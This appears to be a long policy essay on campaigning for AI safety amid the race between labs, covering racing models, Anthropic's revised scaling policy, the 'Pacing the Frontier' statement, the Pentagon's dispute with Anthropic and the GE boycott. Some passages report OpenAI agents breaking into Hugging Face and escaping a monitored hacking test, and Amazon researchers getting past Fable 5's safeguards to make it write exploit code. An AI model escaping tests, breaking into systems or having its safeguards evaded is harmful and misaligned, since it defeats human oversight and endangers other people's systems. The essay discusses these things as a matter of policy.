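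But a self-interested rival would raise its own precautions from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is now very likely to win. The careful team then wins a third of the time and gets a higher payoff than before, and the risk of disaster falls to 12%. So the claim that one company's restraint is useless holds if its rivals ignore the danger or can't tell whether the restraint is real, but it is much weaker if they fear a disaster too.

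In the model, a team loses little by making a small concession, even when its rival does not respond. A team that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 alone gives up about 3% of its expected payoff.

### One winner or several

In the model, the first team to finish wins the whole prize, but the AI market of 2026 has not worked that way. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and business customers in the spring, though part of its revenue lead comes from how it counts sales through cloud partners. In a winner-take-all market, Anthropic would have pulled further ahead, but the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter. Google, which panicked over a rival's chatbot in 2023, is back among the leaders.

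Customers don't behave as if anyone has won, either. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody could make "a three- or five-year bet in this space" because a newcomer might leap ahead. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's price cuts suggest it was worried about losing customers.

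The winner-take-all belief is mostly about what happens once AI systems can do AI research, rather than about sales of today's models, because a developer whose models improve themselves might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also reports large gains from AI in its research, and neither company has pulled away. That is some evidence against a runaway lead, but it may be a poor guide to what happens once AI can do research without people.

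### What the leaders say they believe

Several leaders have said publicly that the industry may need to slow down and that no company can do it alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis both suggested early in 2026 that one company could not slow development without help from regulators. OpenAI's Sam Altman came to a similar view after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, to give society time to prepare. He also told reporters he had discussed this with White House officials and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

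Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest argument for staying in front. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence everyone else. On this view, a careful company protects the public by staying at the frontier.

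This reasoning is convenient for a company that also makes more money at the frontier. It could still be true, but every developer can use it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each think they are the careful one, all three will race and regard a rival's success as a near-disaster. In the model, that means a high e, the enmity that makes teams cut precautions.

Campaigners can test a lab leader's claim to be racing only because rivals are by asking what the company would do with a comfortable lead. If the claim is true, the company should be willing to slow down. Anthropic has promised to do so under certain conditions, in the same policy that dropped its older, simpler promise to pause.

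### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic wrote at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The company hoped other developers would copy the policy and start a "race to the top".

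The May 2025 version still included the promise. If Anthropic could not show that it had met the required safeguards, it wrote, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". It could use quicker interim measures if they gave the same assurance.

Anthropic's promise also had an exception, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to reach one of the dangerous thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers missed the exception and thought the promise was absolute.

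On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone. The company also promised a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

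An appendix contains what remains of the pause:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match their safety, and delay until it does |
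| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The main reason given was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. He added that it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

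Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Government action had also been slower than it hoped, and the policy seemed to call for security that the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible".

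Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell below the next threshold, because crossing it would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down. He thought the company's judgments had been reasonable so far, but a rule is badly designed if it penalizes a company for measuring honestly. He also rejected the idea that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would gain if everyone held back but each has a reason to cheat. He wrote that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

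A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too, so Karnofsky must also doubt that those companies, which he didn't name, want a joint slowdown. In the model, they are the rivals who stay at 0.5 when another team becomes careful. If he is right about even one strong competitor, a campaign that wins a long pause from a single developer would achieve little.

He also predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally stop or significantly slow down because of such a policy. OpenAI's two partial pauses later that year, both after accidents, show that a developer will accept some delay while its rivals keep going, though they don't refute his prediction.

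Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now regarded all safety commitments by AI developers as worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy. They still thought the change made the release of dangerously risky models more likely, and that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose.

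### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of rival developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

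*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a first-day copy of the list of the statement's signatories, lists 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About a quarter were anonymous. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording.

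Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that the signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. But they included many of the most senior researchers, and employees who didn't sign may still have agreed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger.

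The statement makes it harder to shame one company for refusing to pause. The signers wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so an executive can now answer protesters by quoting the company's own safety researchers. Endorsing the statement also required very little of the companies because the signers asked the government to do the work, and a developer can support pacing in principle for years without conceding anything.

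But the argument about collective action covers only measures that would put a company behind its rivals. OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to monitor the hacking test in which its agents escaped. A company that cites the statement as a reason to refuse a measure like that monitoring is using it dishonestly, and campaigners can point that out. Johnston himself welcomed the statement, telling Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

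In September, state lawmakers asked for more. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from sponsors in New York, Illinois and California, called on the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" themselves, with independent parties to verify it. This would not need a government to act first, but competitors would have to agree on how fast to develop their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, noted when he signed the July statement that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems.

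Campaigners can turn this joint request into one that a single company can grant. They could ask OpenAI and Google to publish the conditions under which they would slow down, as Anthropic did in its appendix, and to say what evidence about their rivals they would accept. Such a promise would not require a company to slow down until its rivals matched it. A company that has endorsed pacing would also struggle to explain a refusal.

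### When the race helps campaigners

Johnston originally worried that the race made concessions too damaging to developers for a campaign to win them. Jamie Harris, whose forum post Johnston was commenting on, replied that if a developer is terrified of falling behind, anything that might slow it by even a few months is a surprisingly powerful threat. Harris also listed ways a campaign could hurt a developer besides lost sales, including wasted company time and the risk of harsh regulation.

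This reply was the main reason Johnston became less sure of his view. The greater the financial prize, he wrote, the more it costs a company to lose "even a tiny edge", so bad publicity and other setbacks become more expensive, as well as safeguards. He had not concluded that campaigns would work, though, and he still worried that campaigners had no precise demands to make.

A small extension of Johnston's rule shows how the two arguments fit together. Let v be the value the company puts on a week of progress. Fighting the campaign costs it d weeks, and conceding costs it k weeks. D₀ and C₀ are the remaining costs of refusing and conceding, in money. The company gives in when

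D₀ + dv ≥ C₀ + kv.

When the prize, v, is enormous, the money hardly matters, and the company should concede if the campaign would delay it more than the concession would (d > k). The size of the prize then doesn't affect the choice, so a huge payoff doesn't by itself make a company immune to pressure.

Protests alone cause very little delay. When activists block an office door for a morning, some employees lose a few hours of work. Governments can cause much longer delays. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. If a campaign raised the chance of a similar four-week restriction by five percentage points, the expected delay would be about a day and a half.

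That is enough to win some demands and nowhere near enough for others. The times below assume that progress falls in proportion to the computing a measure uses up, at the 20% overhead OpenAI reported for monitoring:

| Demand | Time lost by conceding | Effect of the race on the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Almost none | Helps |
| Promise to slow if rivals do | None until rivals agree | Helps |
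| Monitor dangerous internal tests | Under a day a year, if they use 1% of computing | Helps |
| Monitor a quarter of all computing | About two and a half weeks a year | Uncertain |
| Delay a release by four weeks | Up to four weeks, less if researchers keep using the model | Usually hinders |
| Halt training for three months | Three months or more | Hinders |

Harris is therefore right about demands the company would lose little by meeting, and Johnston's first view holds for those it would lose a lot by meeting. For demands in between, the company's estimates of d and k are too rough to settle the matter, so Luders would expect it to waver. To win a three-month halt, campaigners would have to threaten a loss of about three months, and probably only a government or a mass resignation could cause a loss that large.

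Johnston suggested a way to make the easier demands precise. When animal groups wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't yet know which breeds were best, they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a trusted certifier later approved. He wanted a similar body for AI, so that a developer could promise to run whatever tests the body approved and publish the results. Such a promise is specific enough to enforce, but the company can't be sure in advance how much time the tests will take, which raises its estimate of k.

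Harris's argument also implies that a campaign could raise the risk of disaster if the company refuses its demands and the campaigners carry out their threat. In the version of the model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. If the lead is 0.4 and e is 1, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A campaign that cut the lead to 0.3 without winning any safeguard would raise the risk to 70%. Slowing the second-placed team would lower it. Campaigners who target the leader therefore need a threat that works without being carried out.

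## National security as a defence against critics

When American developers talk in Washington about losing the AI race, they usually name China as the rival. Race framing is the argument that slowing a Western developer hands China the lead, and it can make a dispute over safety sound like a question of loyalty.

A developer that officials consider vital to the nation can accuse critics of helping an adversary, whatever those critics intend. The developer also gains the state as a customer, and sometimes as a protector against other authorities. Its status gives legislators who are reluctant to vote for safety rules a respectable reason to refuse. In Johnston's rule, this lowers D, because campaigners find it harder to threaten the company with regulation. It also raises C if the company might lose contracts or official goodwill by making a concession.

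Frontier AI developers can answer critics by claiming that national security depends on their work. An egg producer can't plausibly say that about its cages, though producers do sometimes get help from the government. In July 2025, the US Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, arguing that they raised prices. But shoppers can compare egg prices for themselves, while hardly anyone can check a claim about who will lead in AI in 2030.

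### OpenAI's case to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Among China's advantages he listed its government's power to marshal money, energy and talent quickly, and the laws that American states were trying to pass, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

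OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It proposed that developers work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis, giving officials access to their models and information about risks. In return, participants would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, classified intelligence about threats, and an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI's example of such a state rule was SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

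The point about enforcement is good, because California can fine OpenAI but would struggle to fine a laboratory in Beijing whose model anyone can download. The number of bills is much weaker evidence, since most bills never become law and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models.

OpenAI also cited competition with China in a submission arguing for wider rights to train on copyrighted work (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). The same submission cited China in support of new energy infrastructure and faster government adoption of AI. An argument that a company uses for nearly everything it wants is weak evidence that any particular rule would help China. Publishing a safety framework takes almost no time away from development, so it can hardly help China much, whether or not broader restraint would.

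Although Anthropic supports regulation, it has made a version of the same argument. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), its prospectus warns that tighter rules in the West could let rivals in less regulated regions develop faster. A warning to investors is weaker evidence of lobbying than OpenAI's submission.

### Money and the fight over state laws

Congress and the White House have both tried to give developers the protection OpenAI asked for. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters argued that differing state rules would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

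In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that overriding the states would take an act of Congress. New York enacted a safety law for frontier developers later that month.

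The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or help China (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) describes the spending as part of Silicon Valley's effort to fend off state rules.

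| Date | Money raised or held by Leading the Future |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launched as a $100 million network |
| July to December 2025 | $125 million raised, including by affiliated groups |
| January to March 2026 | $25 million raised, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million raised to date, including by affiliated groups |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million in hand, after passing $20 million to two affiliates |

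The 2025 total comes from NOTUS (2026), the spring figures from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the June balance from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network had raised about 2,800 times what The Midas Project had in the bank and in pending grants at the end of 2024. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

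Senior officials have accused safety advocates of exaggerating the danger. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

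The accusation is plausible, because big companies can afford lawyers and start-ups often can't. But the strictest duties in SB 53, which Anthropic supported, apply only to the largest developers. The administration also took the danger more seriously once it had reason to worry. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's best model off the market on security grounds.

### What voters will accept

Americans seem much less willing than their officials to trade safety rules for speed. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete in technology. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Large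 majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose the rules. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed without saying that China would benefit from the delay. Naming China would probably have reduced the 80% who chose rules, and a campaign could measure the effect by asking each version to half of a sample. Even a drop of 20 points would leave 60% in favour of the rules.

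People don't always vote on their opinions, however, so election results are a better test of whether framing AI as a race with China frightens politicians. The early results are mixed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported after the June primaries that candidates who wanted safety regulation were "far from silenced", although Leading the Future had by then intervened in nearly 30 races. Three weeks later, Axios found that AI alone was not clearly deciding who won. Legislators can cite China when they refuse a safety rule, but it is far from clear that their voters would reward them for it.

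### The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

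On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security, and cut it off from other agencies and anyone affiliated with the department. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline.

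The government's pressure on Anthropic was very close to a shaming campaign. The government named the company, made a specific demand, set a deadline and threatened the company's reputation and sales. It also targeted Anthropic indirectly, when Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called this a "secondary boycott".

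Anthropic had little money at stake in the restrictions themselves, because the whole agreement was worth about a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a warning that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue "by multiple billions of dollars". The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on the Pentagon.

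On those figures alone, Anthropic should have given in under Johnston's rule. But Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Turner and De Fazio's objection to Luders fits this case, since conviction seems to have mattered more than money. Anthropic may also have expected that giving in would upset its staff and damage its reputation with customers. Defence officials believed Amodei was courting his own employees and engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

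The losses were also less visible than the executives had feared, since Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter. But Anthropic must have lost some sales. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

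The courts have disagreed about the label, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. It noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after the ban and was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

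The judges in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulation. They also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court accepted that some prompts from a federal health agency had failed, but blamed the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. It found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

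Appealing to national security does little to protect a developer when the government is its opponent. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend Anthropic's supply chain risk designation while the case went on. MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war.

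The dispute also makes some demands harder to win. A developer that agrees to limit military uses of its models can now expect serious retaliation, and a rival may take its place, as OpenAI did. But the Pentagon objected to limits on its own use of Claude, so it had no such reason to punish a company for monitoring internal tests or publishing a safety framework.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

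Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

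Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same code. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for a model built to write secure code.

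The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The suspension's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate because the models had been on sale for only three days. The company's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, so 18 days without any revenue would have cost $2.3 billion, but its older models stayed on sale. If Fable 5 would have raised revenue by 10%, the suspension cost roughly $230 million, more than twice the most QuitGPT could have cost OpenAI in a quarter.

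Some of the damage was permanent. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company warned in its prospectus that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). At the time, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimated chance of Anthropic going public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed that November, so the worst fears about its access to investors proved wrong.

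Anthropic also made promises that resemble what safety campaigners ask for. It said it would give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing for government research. Part of this continued nearly two years of earlier work, and the officials who do the testing need not publish what they find. Even so, the government got further with a frontier developer in 18 days than any shaming campaign has.

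The argument that the US must not slow down in its race with China looks weaker after this episode. The administration had warned against burdening American developers, yet it took the country's most capable public model away from American companies for more than two weeks. Nolan reported in July that it later made OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. A developer can still argue that a longer delay would help China, but it can no longer say that the government considers every delay unacceptable. Campaigners asking for a two-week outside test can cite June 2026 as a precedent.

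A serious drawback of the precedent is that officials acted without published standards and gave Anthropic no notice. If campaigns encourage this kind of intervention, officials may use it to punish political disloyalty as well as to impose safeguards.

### The boycott of General Electric

Campaigners met the national-security defence long before frontier AI existed. INFACT, an American group now called Corporate Accountability, began a campaign against nuclear weapons manufacturers in 1984. It narrowed a list of about a dozen companies to three and then chose General Electric (GE), which worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company and also sold light bulbs and refrigerators to the public. The boycott of GE began on 12 June 1986.

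GE refused to meet INFACT. When it had to answer, it said it was delivering on government orders and that critics of nuclear weapons policy were wrong to target a company. INFACT's director, Kathryn Mulvey, replied in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that GE helped to create those orders through lobbying and political donations, and that a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat on its board. Campaigners can make a similar argument about an AI developer that cites national policy after paying to shape it.

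INFACT also found customers who cared very little about the national-security argument. GE made expensive medical scanners, and INFACT asked doctors, hospitals and religious orders with healthcare holdings to buy them elsewhere. Sales representatives who had nothing to do with weapons had to answer for them. Jack Welch, GE's chief executive, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to meet several of the religious orders. The United Methodist Church joined the boycott, and retailers including Safeway and Target began stocking other companies' light bulbs, according to Corporate Accountability's *Boycott stops GE’s nuclear weapons business* (1993). A film about GE's weapons work, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award in 1992.

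Nearly all the figures for the boycott's impact come from the campaigners. Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989) reports that 270,000 people had signed pledges, while INFACT estimated that more than 3 million were taking part and later claimed 4 million. INFACT said it could document at least $75 million in lost medical sales, and Mulvey put the total in the "hundreds of millions". *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort*, a 1992 article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, reported INFACT's progress with hospitals only as a claim.

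GE also increased its image advertising, though the campaigners give different figures. Mulvey described a 400% rise over the first four years. In Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, another campaign leader says GE spent four times more in 1989 alone than in the previous four years combined.

In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division, which made its nuclear weapons components, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion and two seats on the buyer's board. GE called the sale a business decision. Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, called it a victory but noted that two of the campaign's key demands remained open. INFACT ended the boycott in April 1993, when the sale was complete.

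The lost sales alone can't explain that decision. *General Electric* (1988), in Multinational Monitor, gives INFACT's own figure of $6.8 billion for GE's prime contracts for nuclear weapons in 1986. If the boycott cost GE $300 million in sales over seven years, that was about $43 million a year, or 0.6% of one year's contracts. Scanner sales may have earned GE more profit per dollar than weapons work, but they would have had to earn vastly more to make up the difference.

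The end of the Cold War explains GE's sale better than the boycott does. Nuclear weapons supplied about 11% of GE's revenue when the boycott began and only about 4% shortly before the sale. Other big companies were also leaving defence. Ford sold its aerospace business in 1990 and IBM sold its federal systems division in 1994, and neither had faced a boycott like GE's.

Mulvey answers that GE could have stayed and taken a larger share of a smaller market. That is plausible, since GE ranked first or second in two-thirds of its 35 aerospace product lines. The boycott probably made a declining business a little less attractive to keep, just as The Humane League probably hurried Noble Foods' move away from cages that were already becoming useless. More recently, Google gave up military work under pressure when it decided in 2018, after staff protests, to let Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract,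 expire.

GE also sold its weapons work to Martin Marietta, and the factories went on making the components, so a company could leave the business without slowing it. Frontier AI is an even harder target because it is growing quickly and no developer has GE's reason to leave.

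## Chinese developers and the case against unilateral restraint

Unilateral restraint means slowing or limiting one's own AI development when rivals have not agreed to do the same. Many people who oppose it for American developers expect Chinese companies to take over the work, as another company took over General Electric's factories when it left the nuclear weapons business. They argue that campaigners can't make Chinese developers slow down too, and that those developers would do enough of the work, with few enough precautions, to leave the world in more danger.

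Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek makes the models of the same name, the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes GLM. All four publish the weights of many of their models.

### Who can press a Chinese developer

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese consumers could not easily switch to them even if a campaign persuaded them to. Western consumers could boycott Moonshot's Kimi, but in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Waiting customers could have replaced any who left in a boycott that month. People who run the downloaded weights themselves often pay the developer little or nothing, so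 they have little or no money to withhold.

Investors are a slightly better prospect. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and many Western funds own them. Alibaba also invested heavily in Moonshot in 2024, so a fund that asks Alibaba about safety tests can also ask about Moonshot's Kimi. But a group of Alibaba partners nominates most of its directors, which limits other shareholders' influence. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after the US government put it on an export blacklist, and investors who accepted that risk are unlikely to worry about a protest. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund and has no listed shares.

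Chinese technology workers have publicly shamed their employers over working hours. In 2019 programmers used a page on the code-sharing site GitHub to name companies that expected them to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Browsers from Tencent, Alibaba and others blocked the page, but in 2021 China's highest court declared the schedule illegal. Chinese AI researchers do not seem to have organised anything similar about safety. Almost all the early signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for American companies.

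The Chinese press can put strong pressure on companies. State television names and shames companies every March in a consumer-rights programme, and after state media attacked Apple's warranty terms in 2013, its chief executive apologised and improved them. But the authorities decide whom state media attack. The Western press has much less effect. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported on allegations that Moonshot had paid influencers, and the company still released the model's weights on 4 November, as announced.

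Foreign campaigners would struggle to use Chinese courts, because a 2017 law makes foreign nonprofits register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor before they can work in the country. Campaigners can get further with regulators at home. In January 2025 the consumer federation Euroconsumers complained to Italy's data protection authority about DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply, and the authority blocked DeepSeek. South Korea suspended new downloads the next month, then allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. Regulators can evidently bargain with a Chinese developer over access to their markets, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

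Chinese regulators have more power over these companies than any other audience does. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Western campaigners have no direct influence over those regulators.

The most promising targets are probably the Western companies that use or host Chinese models, such as the coding company Cursor and the American cloud companies that rent out open-weight models. Campaigners could ask a host to run misuse filters on every model it offers. That would make casual misuse harder, but anyone with enough computers could still run the weights themselves without the filters.

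### What happened in other industries

In 2011 Greenpeace won a promise from the Chinese sportswear company Li-Ning to eliminate toxic discharges by 2020. It had linked Li-Ning, Nike, Adidas, Puma and other brands to textile factories in China that discharged toxic chemicals. Greenpeace had an office in Beijing, and several Western brands, including Li-Ning's biggest competitors, had already made the same promise. Greenpeace later accused Li-Ning of doing too little to keep its promise.

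Pressure over forced labour in Xinjiang went much worse. In 2020 the Swedish clothing chain H&M expressed concern about reports of it in the region's cotton industry. The Communist Youth League publicised the statement in March 2021, Alibaba and other shopping sites removed H&M's products, and the chain's sales in China fell by about a quarter that spring. When a Western campaign touches a subject that Beijing considers political, Chinese consumers and companies may punish anyone who gives in to it.

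When the online clothing company Shein, which buys mostly from Chinese factories, tried to list in London, Western campaigners threatened to sue over allegations of forced labour in its supply chain. In 2025 Reuters reported that the British regulator had approved Shein's prospectus but that its Chinese counterpart had not, and Shein turned to Hong Kong. The campaigners probably made the listing harder, but Beijing appears to have decided the outcome.

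Li-Ning is the closest match for Chinese AI developers because it sold mainly in China. Its example suggests that a Chinese company may adopt a safety standard once its Western rivals have done so, especially if the demand is not political.

### Leakage

When a company gives up a risky activity, leakage is the share of that activity that less careful rivals take over. Suppose a Western developer gives up 100 units of activity, each carrying one unit of risk, and the same activity is 1.5 times as risky when its rivals do it. If the rivals take over 60 units, they add 90 units of risk, so total risk falls by 10. If they take over 80, they add 120, and total risk rises by 20.

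Call the leakage L and the rivals' relative risk r. For each unit given up, total risk changes by

Lr − 1.

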